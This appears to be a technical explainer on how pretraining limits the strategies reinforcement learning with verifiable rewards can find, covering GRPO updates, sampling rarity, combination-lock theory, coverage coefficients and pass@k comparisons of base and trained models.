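# How pretraining limits the ways of reasoning that reinforcement learning can find

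## What does it mean for pretraining to limit reinforcement learning?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. Developers later train it with reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces its own attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

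RL can only act on attempts that the model makes, and at the start those attempts depend on its earlier training. Pretraining might therefore limit RL, because if a model almost never reasons in a certain way, RL has almost no chance to reward it for doing so. Researchers disagree about how strict this limit is, partly because they use the same words for different claims.

### The training stages

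A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next in a passage. An optimizer then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this across a vast collection of documents produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a math problem, it often continues with something like a solution, because the collection contained many problems followed by solutions. Microsoft AI (2026) lists books, academic papers, news and multilingual text among the pretraining sources for its model MAI-Thinking-1, and reports trying to exclude text written by language models.

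Mid-training follows pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that developers use the term loosely, and its working definition is any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually one that mixes more specialized data, such as code and mathematics, with general text. Mid-training uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024.

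Post-training is the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but on chosen examples, each a prompt with a good response. For reasoning models, the response usually includes the reasoning steps. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before RL is called a cold start. The Chinese company DeepSeek used thousands of examples for the cold start of R1, the model it presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). When the responses come from another model, usually a stronger one, the method is called distillation. DeepSeek trained several smaller models this way on R1's responses.

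The kind of RL discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the model's final answer against a known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method can score large numbers of responses without a person reading them. A rollout is one complete response that the model samples during training, and the chain of thought is the text the model writes before its answer. The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

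These stages have started to overlap. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes mid-training data that already contains worked reasoning, and doubts whether a "true base model" with minimal chain-of-thought ability still exists. Some 2026 recipes train several specialist models with RL and then distill them into one student, so the student trains on text that reflects what the specialists found through RL.

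In *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), one of the main studies of what RLVR adds, the "base model" in the central comparison is a small model that had already learned from R1's responses. RL might therefore be limited by the "pretraining prior" in a broad sense, meaning the probabilities over responses that a model has learned from all its training before RL, not just from the stage called pretraining.

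### One GRPO update

DeepSeek-R1 and much later work use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For example, the policy might sample eight rollouts for the problem "What is 18 × 22?"

| Rollouts | Chain of thought | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 × 20 + 18 × 2 = 360 + 36 | 396 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1 | (20 − 2)(20 + 2) = 400 − 4 | 396 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 5 | Splits the product, then slips in the arithmetic | 386, 376 and so on | 0 | −0.58 |
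| 1 | Rambles and hits the length limit | none | 0 | −0.58 |

The last column holds the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Two of the eight rollouts succeeded, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and a failed one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

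The next step is to update the parameters. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the general rule, which is to find the direction of parameter change that would make a response more likely and multiply it by the response's score. When that score is the advantage, a positive value raises the response's probability and a negative value lowers it. GRPO assigns a rollout's advantage to every token in it, so a pointless sentence in a correct response becomes more likely along with the useful ones, and a sound opening step in a failed response becomes less likely.

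Clipping and a KL penalty keep the update small. Clipping stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction, such as 20 percent, from its value when the model sampled the token. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model. While training R1-Zero, the version of R1 with no supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps. That run sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses in total.

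Multiplying 18 by 22 as a difference of squares is the more unusual method, but both correct rollouts got the same advantage because the checker compared only the answers.

If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The problem then contributes nothing to the update, apart from the KL term. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this happens most often with very easy and very hard problems. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling new problems until every group in the batch contains both successes and failures. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this, although it requires extra rollouts. It also warns against fully penalizing a response that was cut off at the length limit, like the last one in the table, because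 it may not have been wrong.

### Three claims under one name

Saying that RL cannot find a strategy can mean that the strategy has zero probability, that it is too rare for the model to sample, or that the model samples it but training fails to reinforce it.

Reinforcement learning could never find a response that had zero probability, because reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero. But Wu and colleagues point out that in ordinary language models the last step of the computation, the softmax, gives every token a positive probability, so every finite response that the generation rules permit has one too. (Developers can accidentally reduce some of these probabilities to zero with sampling settings that cut off the least likely tokens.) A model's empirical support is the set of responses with more than negligible probability, so training can expand it by raising a response's probability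 past that threshold. Some papers still phrase their results as if this were impossible. *SAGE* (2026), for example, concludes from a theorem that conventional RLVR algorithms are "fundamentally incapable" of expanding a model's empirical support. Wu and colleagues work out the ideal policy under a reward and a KL penalty, and find that it multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. If the correct responses start with a combined probability of 0.1 percent, that factor can approach 1,000. A conclusion as strong as *SAGE*'s therefore has to depend on some limit to how far training moves the policy.

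The ideal policy, however, takes every possible response into account, whereas real training uses a finite number of rollouts, so rare responses may never be sampled. The model's practical support is the set of responses likely enough to appear in a realistic number of samples. A strategy with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled has positive probability, but it will almost certainly be missing from a group of eight rollouts.

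RL can even make a rare way of reasoning rarer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies models that choose between a key, which usually works, and a hammer, which is worth trying once the key has failed often enough. When the pretraining text showed the switch to the hammer often enough, RL closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy. When the text rarely showed the switch, RL kept rewarding the key and cut the hammer's already low probability by a quarter to a half.

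However, a run of failures is weak evidence that a strategy is out of reach. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) identified five reasoning strategies in small Qwen2.5 models and could steer the models towards each with instructions or examples. In some groups of samples that earned no reward, the model had used the wrong strategy for the problem. So practical support depends on the prompt as well as on the number of samples.

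The remaining claim is that reinforcement learning can fail to reinforce a rare strategy even when the model produces it and is rewarded. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with 32 rollouts per theorem. They ranked each theorem's rollouts by how likely the starting model was to write them. GRPO made most of the common correct proofs more likely, but almost none of the rarest, even though those had also received the full reward.

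GRPO's objective doesn't require this, and He and colleagues suspect it is a side effect of the optimizer. They countered it by reducing the reward for proofs the model was already likely to produce. A model that did no learning solved 7,707 of the 9,600 training theorems. Standard GRPO solved 7,860 during its single pass through them, and the best corrected version, which also took two optimization steps per batch, solved 8,065. The limit in this case came from the algorithm, and a modest change to it reduced the limit.

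Training can also fail to reinforce a good strategy in other ways. If all eight rollouts get 396, the difference of squares isn't reinforced, because every rollout receives the same reward. Training can even favor a worse strategy. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simple mathematical model of training, that when the starting model is poor, RLVR may strengthen an inferior chain of thought that reaches the right answer some of the time, at the expense of the correct one.

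Much of the evidence is consistent with more than one of these limits. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions in a response where an RLVR model's token probabilities had moved furthest from the base model's, and measured how probable the trained model's preferred token had been under the base model. With DAPO, only about 5 percent of these tokens had started below a probability of 0.01, and with a plainer recipe, hardly any had. This is consistent with RL mostly promoting tokens that were already plausible, but the tokens it did not promote may have been too rare to sample, or may have been sampled and not reinforced. A result about single tokens is also weak evidence about whole strategies, because a sequence can be very improbable even when each token in it is plausible. Twenty tokens in a row, each with a 10 percent chance, have a combined chance of one in 10²⁰.

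Distinguishing the claims matters mostly because the remedies differ. If a model sometimes produces a strategy but reinforcement learning fails to reinforce it, a better algorithm can fix this, whereas a strategy that never appears requires more samples, a different prompt, or different training before reinforcement learning.

### Four levels at which reasoning can differ

A style of cognition is a recurring way of working through problems, such as checking, backtracking or compressing several steps into one. If RL produces something new, it may not be a new style. An algebra problem in *DeepSeek-R1* illustrates the differences between kinds of novelty: for a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x.

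Judged only by its final answer, a solver is correct if it gets (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. A tempting wrong answer is 0, which a solver gets by squaring twice and adding all four roots of the resulting equation, even though three of them do not satisfy the original.

Two solvers can reach the same answer to x = √(a − √(a + x)) in different ways. One squares twice to get x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0, factors it into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0 and discards the false roots. The other writes y for √(a + x), so that y² = a + x and x² = a − y. Subtracting gives y² − x² = x + y, so y = x + 1. Substituting this into x² = a − y gives x² + x + 1 − a = 0 without any fourth powers.

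A reusable procedure is one that a solver carries from one problem to others, such as testing every root in the original equation or replacing an awkward expression with a single letter. Style of cognition is mainly a matter of such procedures. In a response that DeepSeek published, the model stops partway, writes "Wait, wait" and re-evaluates its steps. That alone is only a feature of one solution, but DeepSeek also saw the use of "wait" in reflections jump during training, which is evidence of a procedure.

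Finally, ways of reasoning can differ in their medium. A model could carry out the same substitution in English, in the mixture of English and Chinese that R1-Zero sometimes wrote, in a private shorthand, or in the network's internal numbers without writing any text. When DeepSeek trained R1, it discouraged the mixture by adding a reward for the share of words in the target language, and accepted slightly worse performance.

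Evidence at one level does not necessarily apply to the next. A model may use an entirely familiar method to solve a problem that its predecessor could not, or it may write an ordinary substitution in a shorthand that nobody can read. A surprising answer is therefore not by itself evidence of the alien cognition that people forecast, meaning reasoning whose procedures or medium people would not recognize or could not follow.

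RLVR widens this gap because the checker usually compares only final answers, leaving the path, the procedure and the medium free to vary. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that a run can drift any distance from ordinary language while still maximizing reward. The proof does not show that training pushes a model to drift. The paper also acknowledges that many tasks probably need very little drift, and it only hypothesizes that drift accompanies the discovery of new behavior on unfamiliar tasks. If the hypothesis held, procedure and medium would tend to change together.

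DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero on the theory that human examples keep a model from finding "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". But the behavior it chose to show was the algebra response, in which the model rethinks its work in what DeepSeek calls "an anthropomorphic tone".

### The present scale of reward training

When R1 appeared, reward training was a small addition to pretraining, but it no longer is. Lambert's lecture compares the two in GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for three models.

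| Model | Pretraining | RL | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

The Inkling ratio is an estimate, because the developer reported how long pretraining took but not how many chips it used. GPU-hours also overstate RL's share of the arithmetic, because much of an RL run is spent sampling rollouts, which occupies chips without using their full capacity. Even after a large correction for this, the change since R1 is large.

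Beam's run bears directly on the limit from rarity. It produced more than 100 million rollouts, about twenty times as many as R1-Zero's, and more rollouts give rare strategies more chances to appear, though a bigger run also spreads its attempts over more tasks. Outside researchers can seldom check what happens at that size. Wu and colleagues' comparisons of what RLVR gains and loses cover models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, while Beam has 501 billion. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) warns that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly moving beyond the means of most groups, much as pretraining had by early 2023.

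## Why does reward miss strategies a model almost never tries?

How much a larger run helps depends on how rare the strategy is. Suppose that only one strategy leads to the right answer on some problem, and that each rollout has probability p of succeeding with it. A rollout fails with probability 1 − p, so all the rollouts in a group of G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group contains at least one success is therefore

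1 − (1 − p)^G

If no attempt in a group succeeds, the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. In groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the chance of at least one success falls quickly as p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, shrinks.

| Chance of success per rollout | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success | Average number of groups before one contains a success |
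|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 |
| one in a million | 0.0016% | 62,500 |

For rare strategies the chance is close to G × p, so doubling the group size only doubles it. Even if every training problem had called for a one-in-a-million strategy, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would have contained it about five times, and Beam's 100 million about 100 times.

### How far a success moves the model

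A handful of successes could be enough if each one made the strategy much more common. To see how strongly reward pushes, take a model with a single adjustable number θ that succeeds with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The number θ is a logit, a score that the model converts into a probability. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is simply p, and training moves θ in proportion to the slope of p:

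dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1, and about one millionth when p is one in a million.

The effect compounds, because a small slope moves θ slowly and a small change in θ barely changes p. With a step size of 1, raising p to one half takes about 13 steps from 0.1, about 1,000 steps from 0.001 and about a million steps from one in a million. These figures assume that every step uses the exact average gradient, so sampling noise is only part of the problem. Even without it, p would stay near zero for almost the whole run.

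GRPO improves on this a little because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A lone success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. But the probability of getting such a group is only about 16p. Averaged over all groups, the push on θ is about 3.9p, compared with about p for the plain method, so it still shrinks in proportion to p.

Supervised fine-tuning does not have this difficulty. It raises the log probability of an example, and the slope of log p with respect to the example's logit is 1 − p, which is close to 1 when p is tiny. A worked example of a strategy therefore gives the largest gradient when the model would almost never have produced it, but somebody has to supply the example.

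The flat region gets worse as tasks get longer. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyzes a chain of decisions with a reward only at the end, and proves that the gradient at a poor starting policy can be exponentially small in the number of decisions. Many of the higher derivatives, which describe how the slope changes, are exponentially small too. An algorithm that stops training when the gradient is tiny would stop at a policy that hardly ever succeeds.

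### Combination locks

A strategy is often rare because it needs several unlikely choices in a row. The standard model of this in RL theory is the combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a version in which the learner moves along a chain of H states and has two actions in each. One action leads to the next state, and the other ends the attempt. Only the last correct action earns a reward, so a learner that guesses at random has to get all H choices right in a single attempt, which takes about 2^H attempts.

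A lock that *PC-PG* (2020) uses as a test has ten options per step, so the chance of opening it by random guessing is 10^−H, where H is the number of steps. For ten steps, that is one in ten billion. A run with Beam's 100 million rollouts would have about a 1 percent chance of containing at least one success.

Now suppose a checker rewards each correct choice as soon as the learner makes it. The learner tries the first dial until it gets a reward, which takes ten tries on average, then keeps that setting and moves to the next dial. It opens the lock after about a hundred tries. The lock and the odds at each dial are the same, but the tries needed for each dial now add up instead of multiplying.

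Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a version of this for the family of algorithms that includes GRPO. In their setting, a response has N tokens, each token has k options, and exactly one response is correct. An outcome reward judges only the complete response, while a process reward also judges the response so far after every token. The number of checks can grow like k^N in the worst case with outcome rewards, but grows like N × k with process rewards. For ten tokens with ten options each, k^N is ten billion and N × k is a hundred, the same numbers as in the lock example.

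Their result also depends on the starting model. If the model gives the correct response a probability α, the number of checks needed with outcome rewards grows like 1/α, so only problems on which it does little better than random guessing need exponentially many. In an experiment, a small linear model that started with almost no chance of solving some problems improved on them under process rewards but not under outcome rewards. Better pretraining on the same examples would not remove the barrier in the worst case. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that any pretraining method needs a certain number of examples to do better than guessing on the hardest problems, and that with that many examples ordinary training already solves nearly all of them.

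Their process reward is idealized because the checker has the single correct response and compares every partial response with it. A mathematics problem usually has many correct solutions, and judging half-finished reasoning is much harder than comparing final answers. RLVR mostly uses outcome rewards, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes as "entirely sparse" because every token before the last gets a reward of zero.

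A series of easier tasks can replace the intermediate rewards. *TorsionNet* (2020) considers a set of two-action locks, each one step longer than the last. Random search that starts on a lock of length T takes about 2^T samples. A learner that masters the locks in order still searches at random, but it has to find only one new step at a time, so the number of samples it needs grows like T³. For 20 steps, ignoring constant factors, starting on the full lock takes about a million samples and learning the locks in order takes 8,000.

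A learner can also search more cleverly by favoring actions it has seldom tried. The algorithm UCB-VI counts how often it has tried each action in each state and adds a bonus to the estimated value of those it has seldom tried. On a lock, this leads it to the end of the part it already knows, where it tries something new. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows that UCB-VI's losses from exploring grow only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps.

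But a lock with H steps has only about H states. In text, each distinct beginning of a response is a separate state, and Pan and colleagues put the number of states at |V|^H for a vocabulary V and a response of H tokens. A bound that is polynomial in the number of states is therefore still exponential in H. The learner can also tell from a failed attempt at a lock how far along the chain it got, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem does not show which steps were right.

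Rewards can even lead a learner away from the solution. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests algorithms on a "diabolical combination lock", where random search has a 10^−100 chance of finding the best reward. Leaving the correct path earns a small reward half the time, so a learner that follows the rewards it receives learns to leave early, much as rewarding the key made the hammer rarer.

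### Where the best policy lies

A strategy that training never finds may still dominate the policy that the training objective ranks highest. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β sets how heavily drift counts against the policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If correct responses earn 1 and start with a combined probability p, they end with

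p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β))

If p is one in a million, the multiplier at β = 0.1 is about 22,000, and the best policy succeeds about 2 percent of the time. At β = 0.05 the multiplier is about 485 million, and the best policy succeeds 99.8 percent of the time. Lowering β doesn't make the strategy easier to find at the start of training, because the policy is still the starting model and a group of 16 samples contains a success 0.0016 percent of the time for any β. Removing the KL penalty altogether would raise the best policy's success rate to 100 percent but leave the strategy just as hard to find.

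The common factor that Wu and colleagues found multiplies the probability of every correct response, so their relative frequencies stay the same. This factor can't exceed one divided by the combined starting probability of all correct responses. If a familiar method already solves a problem 20 percent of the time, no correct response can become more than five times as likely. An unusual method that starts at one in a million can then reach at most five in a million, even with perfect training and unlimited samples.

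When the reward depends only on correctness, an unfamiliar way of reasoning can replace familiar ones only on problems where the familiar ones nearly always fail, and those problems also provide the fewest successes to learn from. Other pressures could change this. For example, a length limit would favor a compressed style over a long-winded one even when both are correct, because they would no longer earn the same reward.

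The ideal update never lowers the chance of a correct answer on any problem. Repeated sampling shows that some trained models no longer find answers that their base models could, so this loss must come from differences between real training and the ideal.

### Nominal and practical support

A model's nominal support is the set of responses with positive probability. It includes every response that the generation rules allow, because the softmax exponentiates each token's score and the exponential of a finite number is never zero. But a token's probability shrinks exponentially as its score falls, so a token that scores 30 points below the leading one has a probability of less than one in ten trillion.

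Practical support, the set of responses likely to appear during training, is much smaller. To have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in n rollouts, a response needs a probability of about 3/n. That is about one in 1.8 million for a run of R1-Zero's size and one in 33 million for a run of Beam's size. The smaller run can be expected to open a lock with six ten-option dials and the larger run a lock with seven, so the extra 95 million rollouts allow for only one more unlikely choice.

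The same arithmetic limits what anyone can conclude from failures. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 samples without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.00037, or about one in 2,700, at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were that high, a run with millions of rollouts on similar problems would find the strategy many times. But 8,192 failures are also consistent with a rate of 10^−30.

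### The coverage coefficient

So far the learner has sampled from its current policy and reinforced whatever succeeded. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) ask how much more efficient a cleverer algorithm could be. They count the samples drawn from the model separately from the reward labels, meaning the responses that the algorithm submits to the checker.

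Their results are for linear-softmax policies. Such a policy describes each response by a fixed list of d numbers, called features, and assigns it a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(⟨θ, features⟩ / β)

The angle brackets stand for a weighted sum of the features, and training can change only the weights θ. This corresponds to a language model with every layer frozen except the last.

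They measure the starting model with the coverage coefficient:

C_cov = the largest value of (probability under the best policy) / (probability under the starting model)

The maximum is over all prompts and responses, and the best policy is the KL-regularized one from above. A large coefficient means poor coverage. Informally, the coefficient is the number of responses one must draw from the starting model to get a good one by chance. For the one-in-a-million strategy, it is about 998,000 with β = 0.05. With β = 0.1 it is only about 21,600, because the best policy would use the strategy just 2 percent of the time. An algorithm that never finds the strategy therefore loses little on the KL-regularized objective.

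Foster and colleagues prove that, unless an algorithm submits a large share of all possible responses to the checker, the number of samples it needs is at least on the order of

min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The second term is a ceiling on how bad coverage can get, since the best policy can't multiply any probability by more than that. (The formal theorem is slightly weaker, with half the exponent in the second term, and it requires a large number of features.)

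In the proof, one good response is hidden among many. The starting model nearly always produces a useless response and very rarely the good one. The algorithm can sample from the model under any weights, but other weights make the good response likely only if they point in almost exactly the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. The alternative is to sample from the starting model until the good response appears, which takes about C_cov samples. Because the proof allows sampling from every retrained version of the model, a better training objective can't get around this limit.

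An algorithm can need far fewer reward labels than samples. In the linear setting, differences in reward depend only on d features, so once an algorithm has labels for enough different combinations of features, it can predict the reward of unlabeled responses. For an earlier algorithm, XPO, the number of labels needed grows like d²/ε² however bad the coverage is, where ε is the permitted error. But nobody knew how to run XPO in a reasonable time.

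Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm keeps both quantities manageable. It begins by drawing many pairs of responses from the starting model and comparing their features. It collects rewards only for pairs whose feature difference is unlike those of earlier pairs. These selected pairs form the spanner, which stays small however many pairs the algorithm draws.

The algorithm then fits a linear prediction of the reward to the labels it has. To choose its next response, it draws repeatedly from the starting model and accepts each draw with a probability proportional to exp(predicted reward/β), ignoring predictions about features that the spanner does not cover. It submits the accepted response to the checker, adds the result to its data and refits the prediction. The number of samples grows in proportion to C_cov, in line with the lower bound, while the number of labels does not depend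 on C_cov.

Needing fewer labels would be valuable if each label required a human expert or a slow formal check. In typical RLVR, the checker is a program that takes little compute, while sampling takes a large share of the total, so the saving is mostly on the smaller part. SpannerSampling also does not produce a retrained network that uses the rare strategy by itself. For each answer, its final policy must again draw about C_cov responses from the starting model and select among them.

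Foster and colleagues give a reason to accept this awkward arrangement. They consider algorithms that explore only with responses sampled from the trainable models, as GRPO does. In the linear setting, no such algorithm can guarantee both few labels and a reasonable running time, assuming a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for randomized algorithms. GRPO checks every rollout, so poor coverage increases the number of labels it needs as well as the number of samples.

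### Searching token by token

C_cov compares the probabilities of complete responses, and the probability of each response is the product of its token probabilities. Foster and colleagues also define a token-level coefficient, the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for the next token, given the same preceding text. If the best policy makes each token at most twice as likely as the starting model does, the token-level coefficient is at most 2, but C_cov can reach 2^H for a response of H tokens, or about 10^30 for 100 tokens. For the lock with ten dials, the token-level coefficient is about 10 and C_cov can be close to ten billion.

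The amount of work the multi-turn algorithm needs depends on the token-level coefficient. The algorithm returns to the beginnings of earlier responses and tries different continuations. It works from the last position in the response back to the first, and at each position learns how much reward to expect after each possible next token. The steps can also be larger than tokens, such as the lemmas of a proof.

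This algorithm needs rewards only for complete responses, which is surprising because opening the lock efficiently seemed to require a reward at every dial. Its efficiency depends on the extra assumption that the best policy is itself a linear-softmax policy at every token. Under that assumption, the expected reward from an unfinished response is in effect a linear function of its features, so a modest number of labels is enough to estimate the value of many unfinished responses. Foster and colleagues show that the assumption can fail even when the reward is linear in the features. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study a token-by-token linear model without this assumption, and find that the resources needed to learn from outcome rewards still grow exponentially in the worst case.

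Token-by-token search is therefore efficient only when the learner can judge an unfinished attempt. It can do this directly with a process reward, or with an estimate learned from outcome rewards if value follows a pattern simple enough to learn from the available successes. Foster and colleagues call their multi-turn guarantee a proof of concept because its complexity is polynomial but much worse than SpannerSampling's in every respect except coverage.

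### From linear models to deep networks

Training a deep network changes its features as well as its last layer. Foster and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that fine-tuning sometimes changes a network so little that a linear model approximates it well. But the approximation is less plausible when RL uses more GPU-hours than pretraining did.

Foster and colleagues think their lower bounds are relevant beyond linear models, but extending the proof is not straightforward. A real network provides the exact probability of each response it samples, which may give an algorithm more information than the linear setting allows. SpannerSampling depends more directly on fixed features, because it uses them to determine which responses are new. The researchers expect that using computation to find representative responses will also help beyond linear models, but say it is less clear how to handle realistic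 models such as transformers, the networks behind current language models.

The larger gap is between the proof's worst case and ordinary problems. Nothing the model learns elsewhere makes the hidden response in the proof easier to guess, but strategies for mathematics or programming share parts with one another. If reward on easy problems teaches a model to check its sums, it may start checking them on hard problems too, which would raise its chance of success there before it had solved any of them. The arithmetic above leaves out this kind of change in p during training. Experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

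Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared two deep networks, estimating how likely Qwen3-8B and its base model were to correctly answer each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Post-training raised the likelihoods over most of the range of difficulty, but the estimates for the hardest problems were zero for both models. The theory would predict this result if those problems lay outside the base model's practical support. However, an estimate of zero from a limited number of samples could conceal a small but usable success rate, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

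## What does repeated sampling reveal about reinforcement learning's limits?

To find out whether a model has learned to solve anything new from reinforcement learning, researchers sample many responses per problem from the model before and after training, and compare which problems each version solves at least once. They take many samples because a success rate too small to notice in a handful may show up in a few hundred. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Trained models usually score higher than the models they started from when k is small, but the original models often do better when k is large.

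### How pass@k works

If each response to a problem is correct with probability p, the formula is the same as for a group of rollouts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly. The standard estimator draws n responses, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones, so the fraction is the share of groups of k that contain no correct response. With four responses, one of them correct, and k = 2, both responses are wrong in three of the six possible pairs, so the estimate is 0.5. The first formula, with the observed rate of 1/4, would give 0.44, and estimates made that way are too low on average. A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its problems.

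For example, the curves would cross if a base model solved each of 100 problems 2 percent of the time, while a trained model solved 60 of them 90 percent of the time and never solved the other 40.

| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 8 | 15% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at k = 46 samples. The trained model is still the better choice for someone who wants one good answer, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reading any change in pass@256 together with pass@1.

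Comparing models at large k is useful only if somebody could realistically make k attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows, the score depends more on whether each problem has any chance of success and less on how large that chance is. Every permitted response has a positive probability, so every model's score would eventually approach 100 percent.

### The crossing curves

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found crossing curves in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that another group had trained with GRPO on two sets of school and competition problems. They also included two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school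 word problems (GSM8K) to the 30 problems of a difficult US high-school competition (AIME24).

With one sample per problem (k = 1), the trained models scored higher, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Even a trained model's lead of nearly 30 points on AIME24 at small k disappeared as k grew.

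Yue and colleagues also tracked a GRPO run of their own, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and held back 821 similar ones for testing.

| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
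| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while pass@256 fell from 66.3 to 64.3. Even on the problems it was training on, the model became much more likely to succeed in one attempt but did not solve more problems in 256 attempts.

The paper's claim that base models score higher at large k on all benchmarks is slightly too broad. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on MATH500, all six trained models had a pass@256 of 96.4 to 97.4, slightly above the base model's 96.2. The training runs were also small. With 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem, 450 steps produce about 461,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total.

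The lists of solved problems show the same pattern as the averages. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

The trained model may fall behind the base model at large k because training makes its output less varied, so that extra attempts mostly repeat earlier ones. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over tokens, until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's. The trained model did slightly better at large k but still fell behind. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem during training instead of eight also helped a little, but a KL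 penalty made pass@128 much worse.

### Could the base model have written the same responses?

Yue and colleagues then asked whether the trained model's responses were new to the base model. They sampled 16 responses from each model to two AIME24 problems and measured the base model's perplexity on each response. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so it is low when the base model predicts the text well. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's most predictable responses. This is what one would expect from sharpening, where training makes responses the model could already produce more frequent without adding new ones.

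However, two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is poor at detecting rare strategies because it averages over tokens. In a response of 1,000 tokens, replacing one near-certain token with a one-in-a-million token raises the perplexity by only 1.4 percent, but makes the response a million times less likely. A trained model could therefore take a decisive step that the base model almost never takes, and its response could still have a low perplexity.

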